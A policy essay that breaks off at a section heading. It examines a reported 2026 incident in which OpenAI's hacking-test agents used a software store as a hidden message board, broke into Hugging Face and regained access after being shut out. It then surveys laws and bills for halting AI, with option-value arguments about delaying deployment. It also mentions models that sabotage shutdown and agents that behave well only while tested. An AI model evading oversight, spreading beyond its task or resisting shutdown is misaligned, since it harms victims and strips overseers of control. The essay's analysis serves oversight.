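In July, Hugging Face could defend its own servers without anyone's permission, but it did not know who was attacking them. OpenAI was running the agents responsible and had already passed up a chance to stop them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scanning to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that the agents were using a shared software store called Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Under Perez's classification, a stop was available but not used.

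A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. Responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. But the managers responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the open internet the next day.

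*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face detected them with a system that uses language models to pick out real threats from many security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

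Hugging Face could do all this without identifying the intruder, but investigating the attack was harder. It first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but their safeguards against misuse blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own computers. The attacking agents' own safeguards, meanwhile, had been deliberately reduced for the test.

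When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know whether the agents ran on a commercial service or on a downloaded model, so it did not know whom to ask to stop them. A model provider can cut off a customer, but if the attacker runs a downloaded copy, the request has to go to whoever hosts the computers.

OpenAI did not recognise its own agents either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later another internal alert led OpenAI staff back to ExploitGym, and about five and a half hours after that alert they began to shut the tests down, still seeing no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face about revoking them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison,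 in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's records also turned out to contain the address of an OpenAI server, whose significance nobody had recognised at first. OpenAI (2026) announced its responsibility on 21 July, eight days after the last recorded action.

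Hugging Face had shut the agents out of its systems but had not halted them. OpenAI's tests were still running on 19 July, when agents based on a different model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. Perez's five kinds of stop do not quite cover this situation, in which a victim ends an intrusion but the agents continue elsewhere. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family by 23 July, but it later found one more version and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI needed more than a week to find every running version of its own unreleased model, and an outside regulator could hardly expect to do it faster.

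The public depended on the two companies for an account of these events. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the victim's 23-page report in late July with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI published its full report four weeks later, conceding that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also claimed that its newer monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. No one can check that claim against the original events, but a warning alone would not have been enough, because staff had received one on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI's more relevant remedies are to specify who may pause an activity and approve its restart, and to end tests automatically when on-call staff do not answer an alert.

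## What powers to halt an AI system exist in law, and what is proposed?

In the two stops in the summer of 2026, the US government used export controls against Anthropic, and Hugging Face defended its own servers. Neither stop relied on a law written for halting AI. Few such laws exist. Perez examined forty instruments of AI governance, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found a binding stop requirement in seven. The other thirty-three either do not address halting or mention it without legal force.

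Perez counted a provision if it lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires designers to build in the capacity to halt. His count somewhat understates how far the law provides for halts. Thirteen of the forty instruments are US state statutes on companion chatbots, all dealing with much the same problem, and without them the figure would be seven out of 27. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and some of these contain halt powers (legal authority to have a system slowed, suspended or shut down). In Texas, for example, the responsible department must restrict or withdraw the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe operating condition, so a regulator there has a clearer legal route to stopping a robotaxi than to stopping an AI agent that pays a company's bills.

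| Instrument | What sets off a stop | Who acts | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | A risk that the system's user or an authority identifies | The user suspends its own use; authorities can order withdrawal or recall | The running system, or its sale |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central government agency can require a shutdown | The running system |
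| Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | Breach of a safety duty | The science minister can order the company to cease | A service or its use |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | A serious incident | Companies must respond; agencies can require suspension or recall | The running system, or its sale |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal content, or refusal to correct a violation | The provider stops the content; regulators can suspend the service | Content or a service |
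| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a violation | The provider limits or stops the service; regulators can order it stopped | A service |
| California, AI Transparency Act (2024) | A licensee disables the labelling of AI-generated content | The provider revokes the licence within 96 hours | That licensee's use |

Many countries had no binding AI statute in July 2026, and so no AI-specific power to halt a system. Perez lists the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, India and Singapore among them.

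### The European stop button

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as employment and education. The system's provider must build in this ability, and the system must halt in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state, and for an AI agent, which state is safe may depend on which part someone stops first.

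Article 26(5) also requires the deployer, the Act's term for the operator, to monitor the system against the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend its own use and inform the provider and the authorities. Perez mainly criticizes the Act for letting the deployer judge for itself whether it has to stop, and for giving it no independent means of finding the risks.

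Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Even after those dates, an agent that answers suppliers' email would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

Under the EU AI Act, public authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a risky system, but they have no power over the stop button itself. Recall includes disabling a system that deployers already have, so an authority can indirectly halt a running system. The procedure is slow, because a company may have up to fifteen working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. For general-purpose models, which underlie most agents, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Such an order would work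 on a hosted model but not on copies of published weights. The maximum fine for refusing is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also specifies who must notify whom after a problem, but it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running. A business that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on these duties, even if another company trained the underlying model and still runs it. The original provider must give the new one the reasonable technical access it needs to comply, but the Act does not mention help with an emergency stop.

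### Korea and Vietnam

In South Korea, Article 60 of the 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency order developers, providers or users to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a company that hasn't built it could plausibly cite its absence as good cause for not complying.

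Another reason Perez doubts the Korean power is that so many agency heads hold it and none has the staff or procedures to use it. The newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, solves neither problem. It provides for research into how a shutdown under the older Act might work, which suggests that this is still unclear.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility for halting AI systems most fully. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. A government agency can also demand suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act. Systems already running when the law took effect have at least a year to comply, but the authorities can ask for one to be stopped earlier if they determine that it could cause serious harm.

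None of these laws addresses how an agent runs across several companies' equipment. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the connections between the agent's program and its tools, the server running the program, the servers running the model, their processors, and the power supply. No law in force names the servers, processors or power supply, and none provides for a halt at several places at once.

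### Reporting without stopping in the United States

The United States has no federal law on halting AI. President Trump's June 2026 Executive Order 14,409 directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order gives security tasks to five officials without putting any of them in charge. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, recommends internal controls and outside audits but contains nothing on stopping a system.

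State laws mostly require companies to report problems. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both cover incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law specifies what the authority should do next or gives it power to interrupt the model. A duty to report also does not guarantee that the company will stop the model itself, though a well-run company presumably would. OpenAI, for example, let its hacking test continue after a warning.

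### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January, after which a member would have to reintroduce it.

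The bill applies to AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts personal, academic and other non-commercial uses.

The revenue condition could exclude the newest models. Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, so on a literal reading it had earned nothing in the previous year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. An update could close this gap, for instance by counting revenue from a company's whole family of models.

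CISA would require each covered company to maintain the ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. In writing the rules, CISA would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The sponsors describe the result as a graduated response framework, but the text only requires CISA to consider one.

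**What counts as an incident.** The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four things had happened:

- a system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
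- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

Only the condition on deaths and damage requires harm, so the Secretary could often act before anyone was hurt. The condition on unintended goals has no minimum level of seriousness, so an agent that pursued a trivial goal of its own might technically qualify. The Secretary's response would still have to be proportionate.

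The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and allows the model to be restarted later. The government would check compliance through an audit, inspection or other review, which goes further than the European rules, and would report to Congress. The bill does not say when an order expires or what a company must prove to restart its model.

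A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would remain in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Unless the court moved quickly, a wrongful order could keep a model offline for a week or more before anyone outside the department ruled on it.

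The government could fine a company up to $2 million a day for violating the Act and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. These fines may not deter the largest companies. A company that earned $20 billion a year from its models would take in about $55 million a day, so paying the maximum fine would cost less than shutting down all its models. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce compliance, which would probably matter more than the fines.

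A little-noticed clause may weaken both remedies. A technical defect that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty log, but read literally, the clause would also excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency, as long as the company fixed it within 30 days.

### Testing the bill on three cases

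The bill would work best on a hosted model. Suppose a model starts concealing its actions from its developer's monitoring system. Concealment is a covered incident, and because the developer controls the service, an order could cut off every customer at once. Customers' agent programs would keep running, however, and could switch to another provider's model, which the order would not cover. That weakness is tolerable if the danger came from the original model, but not if it came from the agent's task.

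Even so, the bill probably would not have supported the June order against Anthropic, because it mainly addresses systems that escape control and does much less about systems that people misuse. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the sponsors complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" and present the bill as a remedy. But the government was concerned that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own, and Anthropic maintained that no harm had been shown.

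If other people hold a model's weights, the bill covers only some of the copies. A developer that publishes its weights without running a large hosted service would not be covered. If it also ran such a service, it would have to be able to stop that service, but not the copies on other people's computers. A cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting someone else's model would also be covered, but smaller hosts and private users would not. The bill mentions the release of weights only once, as a factor for CISA to consider when it revises the definitions.

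The bill is hardest to apply to an incident that begins in a test, as the Hugging Face intrusion did, because it covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is reasonable because researchers routinely tempt models into sabotaging a shutdown, and would otherwise have to report every successful experiment.

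OpenAI described the intrusion as part of an internal evaluation that prompted models to pursue advanced hacking, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the open internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. It could add that the bill covers only systems offered to others and that one of the models had not been released. Working through these questions could take a lawyer days, and the agents could keep running in the meantime.

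Congress could fix most of this with two changes. It could count an incident as soon as a system under test affects computers outside the test, and it could extend the duty to maintain a shutdown capability to models that a company uses only internally. The second change might have helped OpenAI halt its agents sooner in July.

### Other bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The power would cover development, where the AI Kill Switch Act is weakest, and could be used before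 an incident occurred. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, two departments could issue orders to the same company, so someone would have to decide which department took the lead.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines on how organisations can track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The bill had not been formally introduced by mid-September. The guidelines would not themselves stop an agent, but a halt order is of little use if the company receiving it does not know which of its agents are running.

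### California's two attempts

California came close to enacting a shutdown requirement in 2024. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to state in advance the conditions for a full shutdown and to consider whether one could disrupt critical infrastructure. In certain circumstances, it would also have required operators of large computing clusters to have a shutdown capability. Neither the federal bills nor any law in force requires this of cluster operators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026), he worried that it would stifle innovation and that the smaller models it exempted might also be dangerous. His concern about smaller models applies equally to the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act.

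Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with an executive order. It did not require companies to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. It gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, and their report came out that week. The report recommends requiring large developers to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency and to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state would gain the power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

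California's proposed halt power is in some ways better designed than the one in the federal AI Kill Switch Act. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu Agency, reports that officials would need strong evidence that a catastrophe was imminent or that people were at serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and investigate afterwards. They would also have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, whereas the federal Act leaves open when an order must be lifted.

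CalMatters describes the power as a response to companies that refuse to contain a system, whereas UA.News mentions no such condition. This difference matters because waiting for a refusal takes time, but acting without one means overruling a company that may already be dealing with the problem.

The report has no legal force, and the California legislature was not due to return until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators on "real shutdown authority". Congress could complicate this, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The barred subjects include the testing and reporting that would provide evidence for using an emergency halt power, but not the power itself. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan issued a summary on 19 November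 describing a version that would let more protective state laws stand, but no revised bill text had followed.

### The dispute over mandatory shutdown powers

Supporters argue that a government should decide who can stop a dangerous system before the need arises. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says in the sponsors' press release that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. The events of July are good evidence for his point, because OpenAI could stop its agents only after it had found them. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies that can monitor and shut down their agents will release them faster and win customers in riskier markets. He may be right, but then companies have a reason to build the controls without a law. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a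 guaranteed shutdown capability. The result shows that the general idea is popular, but it doesn't show that voters have a view on who should give the order.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, argues against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do only what the law requires, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. *Reason* compares the bill with the years of approvals and paperwork that it blames for America's lack of a commercial drone industry.

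The drone comparison applies better to a system of approval before release than to this bill, which requires no permission to launch a model. Thierer's point about speed is stronger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spread through its systems within hours, and the bill's formal steps include consulting two other senior officials. But an order might help against a system that keeps running after the initial attack, as OpenAI's agents did. His worry about a minimum standard is plausible, although the law currently sets no minimum.

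**Political misuse.** An official who can shut down a model can threaten a company that has offended the government. The AI Kill Switch Act would make this harder by requiring an incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and access to a court. But these protections come late, because the Secretary both decides whether an incident has occurred and hears the first appeal. Supporters can fairly reply that the government has already used export controls to take two models offline under an unpublished order, so rejecting the bill would not prevent misuse. But the government could still use export controls to avoid the bill's procedure, unless Congress made the new law the only route.

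A mechanism that can stop a widely used model is an obvious target for sabotage or extortion. Under the bill, the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would have no direct control over its systems. An attacker would therefore have to break into the company or impersonate the government. The bill would add little risk of a break-in at companies that host a model, because they can already switch it off. Impersonation is a more serious problem, and the bill contains no procedure for authenticating an order. Perez recommends verifying both who sent a stop command and whether that person has authority over the system, because a system that accepts any plausible request is easy to take over.

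**Economic disruption.** The June suspension cut off all Fable 5 users for more than two weeks over a danger that Anthropic considered minor. The milder measures in the AI Kill Switch Act, such as disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version, could reduce such disruption, but only if companies build them beforehand. Anthropic's inability to sort its users by nationality showed the need for this preparation. Requiring companies to be able to suspend one capability or one group of users might do more good than the power to order a complete shutdown, which most hosting companies can already carry out.

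**Foreign and copied models.** Opponents can also point out that a US order would stop only the companies that obey US law. Users cut off from an American service could move to a foreign or downloaded model, so the law would weaken American companies without removing the capability. The bill does not exempt foreign companies, but it would be difficult to enforce against one with no American staff or assets. Supporters have a stronger case if they concede this and argue that a partial power is still worth having. Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the models in OpenAI's test all ran on computers that an American company controlled or rented, so an order could have reached them.

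Halting copies of a model would require control over something their holders still need to run them, such as processors. Perez discusses proposals for processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorisation. A system running on them would stop by default, rather than run until someone intervened. This could in principle halt a copied model even if nobody knew who held the copy. But it would work only on new chips with the feature built in, and whoever controlled the renewals could also shut down lawful users. That power would make the objections about political misuse and hostile takeover much harder to answer.

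## When should a deployment that cannot be undone be refused or delayed?

A halt order cannot recall published weights or reverse payments that an agent has already made. In such cases a regulator has to decide before the deployment whether to allow it, often without knowing whether the system is dangerous.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it can be right to postpone a project even when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Their argument applies when the project is irreversible, its future benefits are uncertain and the decision-maker will learn more by waiting. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) illustrates the argument with a tract of land that its owner can develop now or later but can never restore. Waiting lets the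 owner learn more before choosing whether to develop it.

Economists call the value of this flexibility option value, or quasi-option value. In Fisher's model it is:

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

E means the average over the possible futures. The term left of the minus sign is the average result for an owner who learns which future has arrived before picking the better use. The term on the right is the result for an owner who has to pick in advance, knowing only the averages. Extra knowledge cannot make the average result worse, so option value is never negative. This holds even if no one dislikes risk.

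Suppose that deploying an AI system now yields a benefit of 10. Later the system proves either safe, with probability 0.8, or harmful, with probability 0.2. A safe system yields another 40. A harmful one causes a loss of 100 if nobody can withdraw it, and no loss if someone withdraws it in time.

| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 | 22 |
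| Wait, learn, and deploy only if safe | 0.8 × 40 | 32 |
| Deploy now, and withdraw if harmful | 10 + 0.8 × 40 | 42 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and deploy anyway | 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 | 12 |

Irreversible deployment would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test because its net benefit of 22 is positive. Waiting is still better, since it gives up 10 in early benefits to avoid an expected loss of 20. But if waiting provides no new information, it only loses the early benefits, and deploying now is better. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also considers the opportunity to learn necessary to the argument.

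A regulator could easily overstate the case for delay by using the wrong measure of option value. Fisher treats the environmental measure as equivalent to one that economists use for business investments, but *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes them. In the example, learning is worth 20 to someone who has already decided to wait (32 − 12), but waiting is worth only 10 more than deploying now (32 − 22). The regulator should use 10, because 20 leaves out the benefits that people lose during the delay.

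With these payoffs, waiting is better only if the chance of harm exceeds 10% and the tests are reasonably good. If the tests never reject a safe system but catch only half of the harmful ones, waiting is worth 22, the same as deploying at once.

Delaying a deployment makes sense if someone expects to learn something that could change the decision. Refusing it outright makes sense if the possible harm is so large that deploying is a bad bet given what is known now, and nobody expects to learn more soon. In the example, never deploying is better than deploying now only if the harm exceeds 210.

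Developers cannot be expected to make this calculation on the public's behalf. If a developer receives all the benefits and pays for none of the harm, deploying now is worth 42 to it and waiting is worth 32, so it would deploy even though waiting is better for society as a whole.

A small trial often avoids the choice between waiting and full deployment. Suppose the developer first serves a tenth of the users, which cuts both the early benefit and the possible harm to a tenth. The plan is worth 31 (1 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 10) even if nobody can withdraw the trial version, and 33 if someone can. When only real use can reveal whether the system is safe, both figures are well above the 22 from full deployment and the 12 from delay.

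The original 1974 result in favour of keeping options open covered all-or-nothing decisions or simple, linear benefits. Later economists found exceptions for decisions about how much to commit, but *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that the case for keeping options open still holds widely. For AI, the more important condition is that the harm stays in proportion to the size of the trial. A small trial may not stay small if the system can copy itself or someone steals its weights.

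### Systems that nobody can safely test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that some AI systems are too dangerous even to test, and that governments should plan for them. It focuses on "long-term planning agents", algorithms designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to best serve a given goal over a long period. The main current example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which learns to act in ways that earn it a reward. Such an agent might find that the surest way to keep earning reward is to stop anyone from interrupting it. Cohen and colleagues would forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this type and would strictly control the resources needed to build them.

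Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the testing problem in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, a tester has to give it an opportunity to escape. The agent may take a real opportunity, but a capable agent may recognise a simulated one and behave well until someone deploys it. Cohen warned that years of successful tests on weaker agents would be no evidence of how an agent that could recognise the tests would behave.

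Option value does not easily support this argument. If tests reveal little, waiting for more tests has little value, and the example would favour deploying at once. Cohen's case has to rest on the size of the harm, which he thinks could include human extinction. If he is right, the deployment is a bad bet whether or not anyone learns more. He expects research to help eventually, and would relax the ban once there was a sound way to show that such agents were safe, so waiting would have some option value. That value would come from better theory rather than from trials of the dangerous system.

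A regulator would identify covered systems by how developers trained them and what they might be able to do. Cohen suggests listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimating the computing power and type of training that could produce them. Systems trained with clearly less computing power would be exempt, as would those that purely imitate people, because he believes they would not act in radically superhuman ways however well they imitated.

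Both exemptions are hard to apply. Cohen put the computing threshold at ten to the power of "20 something" operations, then said it might be "30 something", a range wide enough to include or exclude almost any model. Today's language models also fall between his categories, since they learn first by imitating human text and then through reinforcement learning. In 2024 he considered them weak reinforcement learners, but *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) described leading models as general-purpose agents that were rapidly developing abilities such as deception and long-term planning.

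The ban would still allow agents that have no reason to plan far ahead. Cohen has designed one that works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens. Its advice can affect the outside world only after that. He concedes that this would be inconvenient for business, because the agent could not interact with the economy quickly. It could not, for example, answer suppliers' emails all day.

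### Licensing by the number of unsupervised actions

Regulatory thresholds are often based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, IBM researcher Takayuki Osogami (2025) argues that this measure is inadequate for agents, because a model can also become more capable by doing more computation when someone uses it. That computation is hard to measure, since agents can store results for later use, share them with other agents or keep learning after deployment.

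Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before a person has to intervene. He assumes that designers can rule out actions that are dangerous on their own, so the remaining risk comes from long combinations of harmless-looking ones. If there is good evidence that sequences of 99 actions carry very little risk, a regulator might allow 100. At the limit, the agent would have to consult a person and could continue only under supervision. The count could include only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and leave out the model's internal reasoning.

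To apply for permission, a developer or operator would submit a list of the actions the agent may take, the proposed limit and how actions count towards it, and evidence that sequences shorter than the limit are safe. An authority would then decide whether to allow deployment. Covered systems are easier to recognise than under Cohen's proposal, because the authority does not have to judge the agent's goals or intelligence. Different kinds of agents would have different limits.

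Raising the limit by one action at a time would be far too slow, but a regulator could double it after each successful review. An agent that started with 100 actions would then reach about 100,000 after ten reviews. A bigger problem is that trials could cover only a tiny fraction of what the agent might do. If it chose from only ten actions at each step, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 actions. The regulator would have to assume that the untested sequences resembled the tested ones, and an agent with unusual plans might well prove that assumption wrong.

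The limit would also give developers a reason to define actions broadly. "Run this program" could count as one action even if the program then did thousands of things. Osogami expects that having to define the actions would force developers to think about what their agents may do. That is probably true, but the regulator should still decide what counts as one action, because developers could use broad definitions to get around the limit.

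Osogami suggests that agents could count their own actions and shut down when they reach a set limit. Models have sabotaged their own shutdown in experiments, so it would be safer for the agent program or an outside service to keep count and cut off access. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance and together exceed the limit, even though each stays within its own.

Human approval at the limit might also mean little. In *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain says that agents should get the user's confirmation before acting in the world, but he doubts that this is enough. He imagines an app that shows a dancing hamster and asks for a list of permissions, which the user grants without thinking in order to see the hamster.

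Cohen would ban the training of dangerous agents, while Osogami would license their deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a licence required only for deployment would not have applied to them. A ban on training could have, but only if somebody had recognised the model as dangerous in advance. Licensing is more workable for ordinary commercial agents. A ban makes sense only for systems whose possible harm is so great that no realistic benefit could justify the risk.

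### Objections to prior control

Refusing or delaying a system can also do permanent harm. The OECD notes that irreversibility can affect benefits as well as costs. For example, a patient may die while a regulator considers a useful medical system. Osogami intends his limits to slow the spread of autonomous agents, and Cohen accepts that a ban would cover some harmless systems. Both put great weight on avoiding catastrophe, which is reasonable for the systems they fear most but not for every agent that runs unattended. A regulator that orders a delay should say what it expects to learn and by when, and the delay should end on that date unless the evidence supports extending it.

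Prior control may be unnecessary. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, warned that humanity could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* replies that the techniques people use with human agents should work just as well. For instance, an operator can limit an AI agent's spending and check its results, as an employer can with an employee. This is persuasive for an agent with a known operator and revocable accounts, but less so for published weights, because anyone can download them and run the model without those limits.

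Unclear thresholds burden even developers whose systems turn out to be exempt. A developer that does not know whether its model is covered may abandon it or train it just below the limit. Cohen is not optimistic about drawing a precise boundary and says governments cannot wait for one. Governments could reduce the uncertainty by giving developers a binding answer before an expensive training run, though neither proposal includes such a procedure.

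A national ban may also move development to another country. Cohen proposes restricting other countries' access to the necessary resources, or making treaties with them and verifying that they comply. Either would be difficult, but this objection to a ban is weaker than it seems. If a foreign model is a perfect substitute, it supplies the same benefits and harm, so refusing the domestic model makes little difference to users. The domestic developer still loses income, and the government loses influence over how the system is run. Those losses matter, but a regulator should ask for evidence that such a substitute exists or soon will.

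**Learning from use.** The most important objection for designing regulation is that some faults appear only in use. Zittrain describes two sellers of the same used book on Amazon whose prices rose until one copy cost about $2.4 million. One seller's software apparently set its price 1% below the competitor's, while the other's apparently set its price about 30% above, probably because that seller did not have the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if anyone ordered it. Each rule made sense, and testing either one alone would have revealed nothing wrong, but together they raised the price every day.

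Some evidence about how AI agents interact with other agents may come only from use, so a regulator that waits for complete evidence before allowing any use may never get it. It can instead allow use under conditions that limit harm while people learn. Staged release limits how many people use a system, an expiry date limits how long they may use it, and delaying publication of the weights means the system can still be withdrawn in the meantime.

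### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer offers a system to a small group and expands access only if the results are good enough. EU Directive 2001/18 describes a similar approach for genetically modified organisms, in which the scale of release increases step by step, and only if evaluation of the earlier steps supports it.

A small trial stage can rule out common faults but not rare ones. If an agent completes 3,000 representative tasks without a serious failure, regulators can be 95% confident that its serious failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If it then handles a million tasks a day, it could still fail seriously up to about 1,000 times a day. Each expansion should therefore be small enough that the remaining risk is tolerable.

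Good results are also weaker evidence if the system can recognise a trial. Osogami gives the example of an agent that behaves harmlessly until a fixed date, by which time it is in wide use. Staged release is designed to catch accidental faults and would not detect this behaviour. If deliberate deception is a serious possibility, the regulator should not allow the expansion without other evidence, such as inspection of the model's internal workings.

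Before the trial starts, the developer and regulator should agree on the conditions for moving to the next stage. Otherwise a developer that has already promised customers a launch date will be tempted to excuse bad results. The developer and regulator also need to monitor how much customers depend on the system, since each expansion makes the system harder to withdraw.

### Permission that lapses unless renewed

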